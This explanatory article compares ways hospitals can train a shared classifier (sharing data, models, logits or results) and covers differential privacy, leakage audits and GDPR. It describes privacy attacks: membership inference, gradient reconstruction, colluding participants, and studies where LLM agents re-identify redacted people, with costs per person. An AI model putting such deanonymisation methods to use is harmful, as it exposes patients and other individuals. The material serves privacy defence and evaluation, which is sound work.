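# What to share in distributed learning: data, models, knowledge or results, and what each costs in privacy, traffic and accuracy

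## The four classes of distributed learning and the terms used to compare them

In distributed learning, several parties train a machine-learning model together, dividing the data, the computation or both among themselves. Companies have long used it to speed up training inside their own data centres, where every machine has the same owner. When the parties are separate organisations that cannot simply give each other their records, what they share instead largely determines how much an outsider can learn about those records, how much traffic the network carries and how accurate the finished model is.

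In a hypothetical example, ten hospitals each hold 10,000 medical images, and doctors have labelled each image with one of ten diagnoses. At 100 kB per image, each hospital has 1 GB of data. Together, the hospitals want a classifier that names the diagnosis for a new image. Another 5,000 unlabelled images are open to everybody, and such a collection is called a public set. Each hospital is a participant, which is a party that holds private data. A coordinator is a party that combines what the participants send, though some designs don't use one.

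### How a model learns, and why the hospitals would train together

A classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The hospitals' classifier has 11 million parameters, which take up 44 MB at four bytes each. For each image, the formula produces ten raw scores called logits, one per diagnosis. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the doctor's label and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch of images, and repeats this many thousands of times.

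A gradient can reveal the data used to compute it, as linear regression shows. Le, Huynh-The and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Distributed Machine Learning for the Internet-of-Things*, give the loss on one record as ½(xᵀw − y)², where x is the record's list of features, w the parameters, xᵀw the prediction and y the true value. Its gradient is (xᵀw − y)·x, the prediction error times the record. If a patient's features are age 60 and blood pressure 140, and the error is 0.5, the gradient is (30, 70). Anyone who receives it knows the record up to one unknown scaling factor. In a large network, averaging over many records and stacking many layers obscure this relation but do not remove it.

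Logits also contain more information than the predicted label. Suppose a model's logits, or scores, for three diagnoses are 5, 3 and 0. The softmax converts them to 88%, 12% and 1%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 4 before the softmax flattens the result to 53%, 32% and 15%, which shows more clearly that the second diagnosis resembles the first far more than the third does. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher), so it learns the similarities between classes as well as the labels. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation in Collaborative Machine Learning* that too high a temperature draws the student's attention to irrelevant classes.

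The hospitals join forces because each has too few examples. If a disease appears in one image out of a thousand, a single hospital has about ten pictures of it and the ten hospitals together have about a hundred. According to *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023), competition between firms leaves data in isolated islands, and privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR restrict collection and storage. The data also differ between hospitals, since a cancer centre and a children's hospital see different patients. Data whose make-up varies from one participant to the next are called non-identical, and they make joint training harder, whatever the parties exchange.

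### What leaves the participant

Four classes of method take their names from the thing that leaves the participant.

In data-sharing, each hospital sends its records once to a coordinator, which then trains the model alone. Hospitals usually remove names or otherwise alter the records before sending them.

In model-sharing, each hospital keeps its records and trains a copy of the same classifier on its own images. It then sends the coordinator the trained parameters or the change in them, called a model update. The coordinator averages the ten versions and sends the average back as the starting point for the next round. This is usually called federated learning, although Shao and colleagues also use that name for other kinds of exchange.

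In knowledge-sharing, hospitals share what their models compute instead of the models' parameters. In distillation, each hospital runs its current classifier on the 5,000 public images, sends the logits, receives the average of all the hospitals' logits, and trains its classifier to match that average. The hospitals can use classifiers of different designs because nobody averages their parameters. Split learning is also a form of knowledge-sharing. The hospital computes only the first layers of a network and sends the intermediate numbers, or activations, to the coordinator, which computes the remaining layers and returns a gradient. They repeat this exchange for every batch of images.

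In result-sharing, hospitals share nothing until each has finished training its own classifier. Each then releases only its results, for example one vote per public image for the most likely diagnosis. A coordinator can train a new classifier on those images, using the diagnoses with the most votes as labels.

| Class | What a hospital sends | When | Upload per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-sharing | 10,000 images | once, before training | 1 GB |
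| Model-sharing | 11 million parameters | in each of 100 rounds | 4.4 GB |
| Knowledge-sharing (distillation) | ten logits for each of 5,000 public images | in each of 100 rounds | 20 MB |
| Result-sharing (votes) | one label for each of 5,000 public images | once, after training | 5 kB |

Model-sharing generates more than four times the traffic of sending the images, and the downloads double that traffic. The low figures for logits and votes exclude the 500 MB of public images that every hospital must download once unless it already has them.

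### Where the classification comes from

The four classes come from *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks and defences. It divides machine learning into four steps: collecting data, training a model, extracting knowledge and predicting results. Parties can exchange something after any step, which gives four "information exchange levels", numbered from 0 for data to 3 for results. Le and colleagues adopted the levels a year later and gave them names ending in "-sharing".

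Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) draw on both surveys in *SoK: Blockchain-Based Decentralized AI*. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security.) They study AI systems in which strangers supply data, computing power and models, and a shared ledger coordinates the work in place of a company. Whoever proposes a training task in such a system has to choose a learning method suited to zero trust, a setting in which no party is trusted because of who it is. Lui and colleagues say the method should learn efficiently from a minimal exchange of information, protect privacy by avoiding direct transfers of sensitive or raw data, and keep communication low with few, efficient messages.

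Sharing little information is a different requirement from sending few messages. A short message naming a patient and a diagnosis reveals a great deal, while gigabytes of well-encrypted numbers may reveal nothing to the recipient. The ban on raw data is hard to reconcile with the classification, because records leave the participant in the data-sharing class. Lui and colleagues describe this class as centralising "private or anonymized data", but they do not specify how much the participant must alter the records before they no longer count as raw. Without enough alteration, data-sharing cannot meet their requirement.

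### Cases that fit badly

The definitions of the four classes are based on the steps of machine learning, but they mix two criteria, what is exchanged and when. Data, models and knowledge are defined by what is exchanged. Ma and colleagues define results as whatever the participants share after training has ended, with no communication before that, so a finished model counts as a result. If ten hospitals average their classifiers after every round, they share models; if they train alone and publish ten finished classifiers, they share results, although each classifier is 44 MB of parameters in both cases.

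Model outputs are also divided between two classes. Distillation with logits on public images is knowledge-sharing, but the surveys place PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) under results, even though it too uses distillation. In PATE, several teacher models vote on public inputs and a student learns from the votes. A more recent method is even harder to classify. *Subliminal learning* is the finding that a model can pass on a trait through its outputs on inputs unrelated to that trait, particularly when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Distributed Subliminal Learning* (2026) turns this into a protocol in which participants send only their models' outputs on random inputs, and a coordinator trains a shared model on them. Judged by timing, the version with one exchange is result-sharing and the version with many is knowledge-sharing, though both use the same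 type of message.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, appears in several classes because it does not determine what the learners send. Lui and colleagues put the version with many cooperating agents under data-sharing, because the agents tell one another which states they met, what they did and what reward followed. That choice is defensible, since those are records of experience. Le and colleagues put one reinforcement-learning method under data-sharing and a closely related one, whose agents exchange trained models, under model-sharing. Ma and colleagues put another example under result-sharing.

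Surveys classify synthetic data differently. Lui and colleagues treat PATE-GAN, a method that generates artificial records resembling the real ones, as result-sharing. Shao and colleagues sort the field into models, synthetic data and knowledge, and count both artificial records and the programs that generate them as data. Another survey, *Private and Secure Distributed Deep Learning* (2025), uses only two main paradigms.

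"Knowledge" is the loosest of these terms. *SoK: Private Knowledge Sharing in Distributed Learning* (Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2025) applies it to more than twenty things that nodes exchange, including gradients, weights, logits, rewards and even the batch size, so by that definition nearly every method shares knowledge. Han and colleagues report that researchers once generally thought a network's knowledge was inseparable from its parameters. Distillation instead treats knowledge as the mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn without copying any parameters. *TallyTrain* (2026) applies the same distinction to methods, separating those that exchange parameters, gradients or compressed model changes from those that exchange objects in "prediction space", such as logits.

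Most of these cases can be classified by what participants send and when they send it. A method is data-sharing if participants send records or substitutes for records, even if a model generated the substitutes. Otherwise, it is result-sharing if they send something only after their own training ends and receive nothing back that changes what they trained. If the exchange happens during training, the method is model-sharing when they send parameters or updates, and knowledge-sharing when they send outputs or activations. Encrypting the content does not change the class. A method that sends two of these kinds of content belongs to both classes.

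Under this rule, votes on public images are results, PATE-GAN moves to data-sharing, and the class of a reinforcement learning method depends on its messages. But classifying a finished model as a result makes it no safer, because its 11 million parameters still depend on private images.

### Who attacks, and what they are after

How much a message reveals depends on who receives it and what that party is prepared to do. A semi-honest party, often called honest but curious, follows the protocol but tries to extract secrets from what it receives. For example, a semi-honest coordinator could average the hospitals' updates correctly for 100 rounds and keep a copy of each to analyse later. A malicious party may also break the protocol by altering, replaying or dropping messages. A malicious coordinator could send one hospital an altered classifier, designed so that the hospital's next update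 exposes more about its patients. A malicious hospital could upload a false update to damage everyone's model.

The distinction matters because a privacy protection that holds against a semi-honest coordinator may fail against a malicious one. Shao and colleagues concentrate on the semi-honest kind. Other attackers take no part in training, such as an eavesdropper on the network or a customer who later queries the finished classifier.

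Membership inference is an attack that infers whether a given record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones, so unusually high confidence or low loss on a patient's image suggests that the model was trained on it. An attacker who does not know how large the difference should be can train imitation models, called shadow models, on their own data. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can learn to distinguish training records from new ones. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, for example if a hospital trained its model only on patients of an HIV clinic.

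Reconstruction goes further and recovers training records, or the inputs behind an exchanged message. The gradient of the linear model above is a small example. Shao and colleagues catalogue such attacks on gradients, parameters, logits and activations, so no class of message is inherently safe. Some of these attacks recover only a typical input for a given label, and the harm then depends on what the labels represent. In a face recogniser each label is a person, and Ma and colleagues report an attack that recovered recognisable faces using only people's names and access to the model. Against a classifier of ten diagnoses, the same attack might yield only a generic picture of pneumonia.

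### Differential privacy

Known attacks show only what people have extracted so far. A guarantee that also covers future attacks needs a definition of privacy, and differential privacy is the standard one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025) is the agency's guide to judging such guarantees.

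Let f be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a dataset into a release. Let d and d′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible releases. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[f(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding, removing or changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller ε means stronger protection, but at ε = 0 and δ = 0 the record has no influence and the release is useless.

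A classic survey technique, which Ma and colleagues describe, illustrates the formula. Each respondent to a sensitive yes-or-no question tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and answers yes or no at random on tails. The probability of saying yes is then ¾ for someone whose true answer is yes and ¼ for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. A single answer doesn't prove what the respondent's true answer is, but the pollster can still estimate the share of true yeses across a large group.

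The parameter ε also limits membership inference. With δ at zero, an attacker who starts from even odds can guess correctly with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This upper bound is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, and above 99.9% for ε = 10, where the guarantee excludes almost nothing. Real attacks may be much less accurate, so researchers also attack protected models to find a lower bound, and the true risk lies between the two bounds. Finding the lower bound takes a lot of computation; Ma and colleagues mention one such evaluation that took 3,000 GPU hours.

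The protection differential privacy gives depends on what counts as one record. If the unit is an image and a patient has five images in the collection, the protection for that patient is up to five times weaker in ε. If the unit is a whole participant, such as a hospital, the guarantee hides whether that hospital took part, which requires far more noise. Differential privacy does not hide general facts, so if the model learns that a certain shadow indicates a disease, anyone can apply that to a patient who was never in the data.

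Releases accumulate. If a hospital publishes several things computed from the same records, the values of ε add up, and so do those of δ. In 100 rounds of model-sharing with ε = 0.1 each, the total is at most 10, so a guarantee that looked strong in any one round has nearly vanished by the end. A sharper result, the advanced composition theorem, replaces the sum for k releases by

ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1),

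at the price of a further allowance δ′. For the same 100 rounds and δ′ = 0.00001 this gives about 5.9 instead of 10. It helps only when each release has a small ε: with ε = 1 per round the formula gives about 220, and plain addition, which gives 100, is better. Ma and colleagues note that later variants of the definition allow tighter accounting still. Releases from separate hospitals do not add up in this way so long as no patient appears in two of them, since each patient's data enter only one hospital's messages.

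This arithmetic affects the choice between classes because some methods transmit only once, while others add traffic in every round.

### Two claims about privacy

The surveys behind the four classes appear to disagree about whether the order from data to results is also a ranking by privacy. Lui and colleagues write that result-sharing ensures "maximum privacy" for sensitive fields such as healthcare because it passes on only final outcomes. Ma and colleagues, who devised the levels, find "no certain law" that ranks them by privacy or security, but they grant that an attacker can extract far more from raw data than from predictions.

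The argument for ranking the four classes by how much they can reveal is sound but has limits. Ma and colleagues invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that nothing computed from data can contain more information about them than the data themselves do. A classifier computed from a hospital's images therefore cannot reveal more than the images. Logits computed from the classifier on the public set cannot reveal more than the classifier, and a vote, which keeps only the class with the highest logit, cannot reveal more than the logits.

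This chain breaks when sharing is repeated. A hospital that sends logits in 100 rounds sends the outputs of 100 different classifiers, which nobody can compute from the last classifier alone, so the theorem does not rank 100 rounds of logits against one finished model. The chain also breaks when protection is added. Records randomised by a coin toss have a proven privacy bound, with ε of about 1.1 for each answer, while a finished model released without any safeguard has none, even though data rank lowest on the scale and results highest. Ma and colleagues judge that differential privacy adapts readily to data, models and results but may lose its effectiveness for knowledge.

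Finished models count as results, so the claim of "maximum privacy" has to hold for them as well as for a list of votes. According to *Knowledge Distillation for Collaborative Learning in Distributed Communications and Sensing* (2026), keeping raw data local does not by itself ensure privacy, since models, logits and intermediate representations can all leak information. Much of the literature still relies on local data as its argument for privacy. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (2026) reviewed 51 studies of distillation between participants and found that 17 analysed privacy explicitly, with a stated assumption, threat model or defence. The other 34 mentioned it only in general terms.

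## Setting the requirements when no party is trusted

Before the ten hospitals pick one of the four classes, they need to decide whom they are guarding against and how much leakage they can accept. In a zero-trust setting, they guard against everyone, including the coordinator and one another. "Zero trust" has a narrower meaning in network security, where the term originated.

### Zero trust in networks and in learning

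Companies traditionally defended the edge of their networks. Anyone who had logged in could reach many files and machines, so an intruder who got past the edge could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide, compares this to an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area is then trusted. The guide calls such an area an implicit trust zone. Designers of a zero-trust network shrink the zone by moving the checkpoint as close as they can to each file or service. They assume an attacker is already inside, evaluate each request separately and grant only the access that the task needs.

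A coordinator can pass these checks, with a proven identity, up-to-date software and an encrypted connection, and still search a hospital's model update for traces of patients. The rules in the NIST guide extend to work with partner organisations, but they concern the decision to grant access, and here the hospital has granted it properly. In distributed learning, zero trust therefore has to cover what a legitimate recipient can work out from a message.

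The requirements also have to cover what a legitimate sender puts into an update. A hospital with valid credentials can upload a false update, and no login check will catch it. Lui and colleagues name the risks that arise when strangers contribute data and no central curator checks it: malicious or poor submissions, free riders who collect rewards without doing the work, and leaks of private data. Leaks are a failure of secrecy, while bad submissions and free riding are failures of honesty. Measures against one kind of failure can interfere with measures against the other. Encryption that hides every update from the coordinator also prevents it from checking them for forgeries, and a public ledger that opens every contribution to scrutiny also exposes the private content. The hospitals should write down the secrecy and honesty requirements separately.

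Some trust always remains. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that a zero-trust design can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it. Each hospital still relies on its own staff and computers and on the mathematics behind the encryption, and these assumptions should be stated in the specification.

### Who might attack, and what each can see

*SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (Oualha, 2025) describes attackers by properties that can occur in any combination. An attacker may be inside or outside the system, may know the model's parameters (white-box access) or only be able to query the model (black-box access), and may only watch or also interfere. For the hospitals, these properties give the following roles.

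| Attacker | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Every hospital's message in every round, unless encryption hides single messages; every combined result | What each hospital receives back |
| Another hospital | The combined result of every round, and its own contribution to it | Its own messages |
| Eavesdropper on the network | If the connection is encrypted, who sends, when and how much; otherwise everything that passes | Nothing, if recipients verify the sender and the content |
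| User who queries the finished classifier | Scores or labels for any image the user submits | Nothing but the queries |
| Holder of the finished classifier's file | All 11 million parameters | Only their own copy |

Attackers can also cooperate. Suppose ten hospitals use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of their updates. If nine of them pool their updates, they can subtract these from the sum and obtain the tenth hospital's update exactly. A specification should therefore state how many participants may collude before the protection fails. An honest coordinator may also have a dishonest employee, and an intruder can try to break into any of the ten hospitals. Lui and colleagues warn that decentralisation can enlarge the attack surface in this way, because participants protect themselves unevenly.

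### The unit of protection

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can change a release, but the designers choose the unit. Researchers in machine learning usually choose one training example. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) compares datasets that differ by one example, which for the hospitals would be one image. Regulators use the word "record" for something larger. In the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that works for consistent application of the GDPR, a record is everything in the dataset known to relate to the same person.

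If a patient has k images, a per-image ε becomes kε for the patient, and δ grows even faster, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 per image and five images, δ is 86 times as large, and an attacker who starts from even odds can be right up to about 99% of the time, compared with 73% for a patient with one image. For a whole hospital with 10,000 images, ε becomes 10,000, which gives no protection.

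Protecting a larger unit, such as a hospital instead of a patient, requires more noise because designers limit how far one unit can shift the result and add noise in proportion to that limit. The noise needed to hide one patient among 100,000 is small compared with the patients' combined contribution, but hiding one hospital among ten takes noise on the scale of that hospital's entire contribution, a tenth of the total. Hiding each participant is therefore practical for a company that trains a keyboard app on a million phones, but hardly practical for a group of ten hospitals.

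Hospitals may not need to hide that they are taking part. If they announce the project publicly, the patient is the natural unit to protect. But a patient-level guarantee does not protect facts about a hospital as a whole. Oualha describes property inference, in which an attacker estimates, for example, what share of the training data belongs to each class. A hospital that considers its mix of diagnoses confidential needs separate protection for it.

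### Measuring leakage from above and below

The ε that a proof establishes is an upper bound on leakage, provided that the program does what the proof assumes. An auditor can also express the lower bound from an actual attack, the floor, as a value of ε, using planted records:

1. Prepare 1,000 unusual images, such as scans with deliberately wrong labels, which a classifier can fit only by memorising them.
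2. Toss a coin for each image. Add it to the training data on heads and leave it out on tails.
3. Train exactly as in real use, with all the protections switched on.
4. Give an attacker whatever a real attacker in the chosen role would see, and ask which images were in the training data. A simple attacker answers "in" whenever the classifier's loss on an image is below a threshold fixed in advance.
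5. Count the true positive rate (TPR), the share of planted images that the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of omitted images that the attacker wrongly names.

The bound follows from the definition of differential privacy. Let S be the set of all releases on which the attacker answers "in". A release falls in S with probability TPR if the image was in the training data and with probability FPR if it was not. The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, which rearranges to

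ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If the attacker finds 10% of the planted images with 1% false alarms, and δ is one in a million, ε is at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Suppose the hospitals had claimed ε = 2. If that were true, an attacker could find at most 7.4% of the planted images at the same false alarm rate, so either the proof contains an error or the program violates one of its assumptions.

An auditor should not announce this after one small test, because the rates are estimates. If 500 images were used in training and 500 were held out, a 1% false alarm rate is only five images. At 95% confidence, the true TPR could be as low as 7.5% and the true FPR as high as 2.3%. The floor then drops to about 1.2, which does not refute the claim. This calculation also treats the 1,000 images as independent trials, although the results all depend on one classifier. The cleanest audit is to plant a single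 record and repeat the whole training many times, which takes far more computation.

A low floor is weak reassurance. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which concerns AI models, advises regulators that a model's resistance to well-known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. The result also depends on the attacker's role, so an audit that simulates a user querying the finished classifier reveals little about what the coordinator could learn from 100 rounds of updates. The auditor must also plant the same unit that the guarantee protects, which for a patient-level guarantee means all the images of an invented patient.

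Average accuracy, a common way to report membership attacks, can hide the worst cases. Pure guessing scores 50%. One classifier might leak slightly about everyone, so that an attacker correctly identifies 52.5% of the members and wrongly flags 47.5% of the non-members. Another might expose a tenth of its patients, whom the attacker recognises with one false alarm per 10,000 non-members, while guessing at random about everybody else. The attacker's average accuracy is 52.5% against both, but the audit formula gives a floor of 0.1 for the first classifier and 6.9 for the second.

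Patients with the disease that appears in one image out of a thousand are probably overrepresented in the exposed tenth. Oualha notes that models tend to memorise rare or unique classes, which makes minorities easier to attack. Audits should therefore report the TPR at a very low FPR, and plant records that resemble the rarest patients.

### Counting traffic and scoring accuracy

For traffic, one formula covers all four classes:

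total traffic = bytes per exchange × number of exchanges × number of participants.

Uploads and downloads need separate counts. In model-sharing, the hospitals upload 44 MB × 100 × 10 = 44 GB and download another 44 GB. If each hospital instead sends its model directly to the nine others, without a coordinator, the last factor becomes 90, the number of sender–recipient pairs, and the total is 396 GB. Data-sharing takes 10 GB.

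Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning*, gives reduced communication as one reason to train locally where bandwidth is scarce, but whether local training reduces it depends on the number of rounds and the amount of data. With 1 GB of images per hospital, sharing models uploads less than sharing data only if the hospitals stop within 22 rounds. At 100 rounds, sharing models uploads less only if each hospital holds more than 44,000 images. The formula also omits computation, which can be the larger burden. Bao and Bindschaedler report that the standard method of differentially private training takes 10 to 30 times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training.

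Accuracy needs two baselines. The lower one is the accuracy each participant reaches alone, and the upper one is the accuracy of a model trained on everybody's pooled data. A method's score is the share of the gap that it recovers:

(accuracy of the method − accuracy alone) / (accuracy pooled − accuracy alone).

If a hospital training alone reaches 80% accuracy, pooled training 90% and a shared method 87%, the method recovers 70% of the gap. Without the two baselines, a reader cannot tell whether 87% is a success. Hospitals that are forbidden to pool their images cannot measure the pooled baseline directly, so they have to estimate it on a similar public dataset. When data distributions differ between hospitals, each hospital should also compute the score on its own patients, because a shared classifier can improve the average while performing worse at one hospital than that hospital's own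 classifier.

The baselines must start from the same point as the method. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, Bao and Bindschaedler list a private model trained from scratch that reached 82.5% accuracy at ε = 8, and another that reached 96.7% at ε = 1 because it was pretrained on ImageNet, a large public collection. If only the shared method starts from a pretrained model, pretraining can account for the entire apparent gain. Chance can also produce an apparent gain, especially when the gap between the baselines is small, and Bao and Bindschaedler warn against mistaking a single lucky run for progress. They re-ran 11 published techniques for private training. All matched their reported results under the original conditions, but only seven fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or model designs.

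### The ten hospitals' requirements

In the hospitals' example, each private image comes from a different patient, so a guarantee per image is also a guarantee per patient, which is seldom true of real archives. The accuracy baselines are 80% for a hospital alone and 90% for pooled training. The hospitals set these requirements:

1. The coordinator may be malicious, and up to two hospitals may help it. Clinics outside the group will receive the finished classifier's file, so they count as possible attackers.
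2. Everything the project releases, including the finished classifier, must satisfy ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 0.000001 per patient in total.
3. One hospital that sends false contributions may lower the others' accuracy by at most two percentage points.
4. No hospital sends and receives more than 10 GB altogether.
5. The classifier must recover at least half of the gap, which means 85% accuracy.

A procedure that published each patient's image with probability δ would still satisfy the definition of differential privacy. With 100,000 patients and δ at one in a million, it would expose 0.1 images on average. The traffic limit is loose, since a 100-megabit-per-second line moves 10 GB in about 13 minutes. Most of the hospitals' choices will therefore depend on secrecy and accuracy, though for phones on mobile contracts the choices could depend on traffic.

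### What the law may treat as personal data

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person, but not anonymous data. A message between hospitals can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, which had passed pseudonymised comments by a bank's former shareholders and creditors to the firm Deloitte. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anyone. It also held that the agency's duty to inform people about recipients depends on whether the agency itself can identify them when it collects the data. On that reasoning, a hospital would have to tell patients about the coordinator even if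 the coordinator could not identify them. The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the EDPB applies the ruling to the GDPR in its draft guidelines.

In distributed learning, the coordinator's legal role may matter as much as the mathematics. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient excerpts without identifying details to an independent research institute. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute can identify the patients. If the recipient instead processes the data on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to identify patients determines the answer for both. A coordinator that follows the hospitals' instructions would then be handling personal data whenever the updates are personal data for the hospitals. Averaging the updates does not guarantee anonymity, since the EDPB points out that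 analysts can sometimes extract information about individuals from aggregates.

Trained models are not automatically exempt either. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and asks regulators to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant for every person in the training data. The opinion mentions differential privacy as a useful technique but sets no value of ε. One test in the draft guidelines resembles differential privacy, in that it compares what an analyst can infer about a person from data produced with and without that person's record.

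The legal standard is looser than zero trust because the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not. But a coordinator's contractual promise not to identify patients does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motive. The law is also stricter in one respect, because anonymising data is itself processing and needs a legal basis, so keeping the training inside the hospital does not take it outside the GDPR.

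These rules may still change. The EDPB's guidelines are a draft, and the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The EU's member states agreed their position on simplifying data protection law on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, which they must still negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

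## Sharing data: anonymised, randomised, synthetic and encrypted records

If the ten hospitals trusted the coordinator, they could send it their images. Each would upload 1 GB once, which takes about 80 seconds on a 100-megabit-per-second line, and the coordinator would train one classifier on all 100,000 images. In this example, pooling the data gives 90% accuracy, which other methods try to approach. Differences between the hospitals' data cause little trouble, because the coordinator can shuffle the images so that every training batch mixes patients from all ten. It can also look for labelling errors, and later train a better model design without asking the hospitals for anything more.

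But the coordinator, its employees and anyone who breaks into its computers can read every record, and a hospital cannot take back a copy it has sent. Copying leaves the original files untouched, so the hospitals may learn of a theft only when the images turn up elsewhere. Plain pooling makes sense when one organisation already holds the data, or when the hospitals would trust the coordinator with their own archives. These hospitals assume a malicious coordinator, so they must either change the records before sending them or stop the coordinator from reading them.

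### Anonymised records

Deleting names and patient numbers is the oldest precaution, but the remaining facts often still identify one person. In a linkage attack, someone matches those facts to a source that includes names, such as a voter roll. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population. In the hospitals' pool of 100,000 patients, 20 postcode areas, two sexes and 80 years of birth dates make about 1.17 million combinations. If the patients were spread evenly, 92% of them would be alone in their combination.

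Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of such identifying facts in a table to match at least k records. If the hospitals replace the birth date with the decade of birth, only 320 combinations remain, with about 310 patients in each on average. They can delete or merge the few groups that are still too small. An attacker who knows a neighbour's age, sex and postcode then finds at least k matching records and can't tell from those facts which one is the neighbour's.

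A k-anonymous release can still reveal the neighbour's diagnosis. If everyone in the group has the same diagnosis, the attacker learns it without knowing which record is the neighbour's. Combining two releases can also reveal a diagnosis. Suppose a patient visited two hospitals, and each published a group of five that includes the patient. If HIV is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, the attacker learns that the patient has HIV. Differential privacy limits how much repeated releases can reveal, but k-anonymity has no such limit. K-anonymity also depends on a list of the columns that outsiders might know, so it cannot be applied directly to free text such as doctors' notes.

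Free text used to be partly protected because matching it to a person took an investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models remove that protection. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, deleted the direct identifiers from their profiles, and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 87. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

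For larger tests they built a pipeline in which one model condenses each person's posts into a list of telling details and a search finds the most similar candidates. A stronger model compares the best of these and gives a confidence level, so that the attacker can ignore doubtful matches. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and recall is the share of all people whom the attacker correctly matches.

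| What the attacker matched | Candidates | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users to real names, by web search | the open web | 90% | 67% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 99% | 45% |
| Reddit users' earlier comments to their later ones | 10,000 | 99% | about a third |
| Film fans across different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 99% | 2.8% |

An older matching technique, designed for film ratings, reached 0.1% recall on the LinkedIn task. The figure for film fans was low because they revealed so little. About half of them had mentioned only one film in both places. Among those who had mentioned ten or more in both, recall at 90% precision was 48%.

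These numbers probably overstate the danger to an average person. People who link their accounts publicly may care little about anonymity, and every person in these tests had a true match among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high, but argue that the low rate of false matches should carry over to real attacks.

Masking names gives only limited privacy. For *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, removed direct identifiers, and asked 15 model configurations to identify the speaker. The five best named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, at its highest reasoning setting, made a confident guess in 36% of the interviews, and about 94% of those guesses were right. Without web search, three models with downloadable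 weights identified the speaker in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using only what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li then tried defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. Standard software that masks names, places and organisations reduced the models' average success only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The clue was often an ordinary phrase, such as one combining a role, a project and a time span. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut average success to 34%, but it also makes the data less useful for research. Since all the subjects had a public presence, these rates do not estimate the risk for the general population. In 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published after redaction, Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks, though nobody can confirm those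 identities.

Hospital records differ from career interviews because few patients describe their illnesses online. But a note that mentions an occupation, an accident and a rare disease contains the same kind of identifying combination. At the cost per person reported by Lermen and colleagues, an attacker could try to identify all 10,000 patients of one hospital for $10,000 to $40,000.

The data holder can't see anonymisation fail, because the linking happens on someone else's computer, perhaps years later and with sources that did not exist at release. The hospitals can check for this weakness before release by counting unique combinations of values and paying a team to attack a sample. Anonymisation suits short tables with a few coarse columns that go to a known recipient under contract. It is also a sensible first step before any other method, but it isn't enough protection if the coordinator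 may be malicious.

### Randomised records

A participant can instead randomise each record before sharing it. In local differential privacy, the guarantee covers each individual report, so it holds even if the collector is the attacker. The coin-toss survey described earlier is an example with an ε of about 1.1, and the same idea works for any ε.

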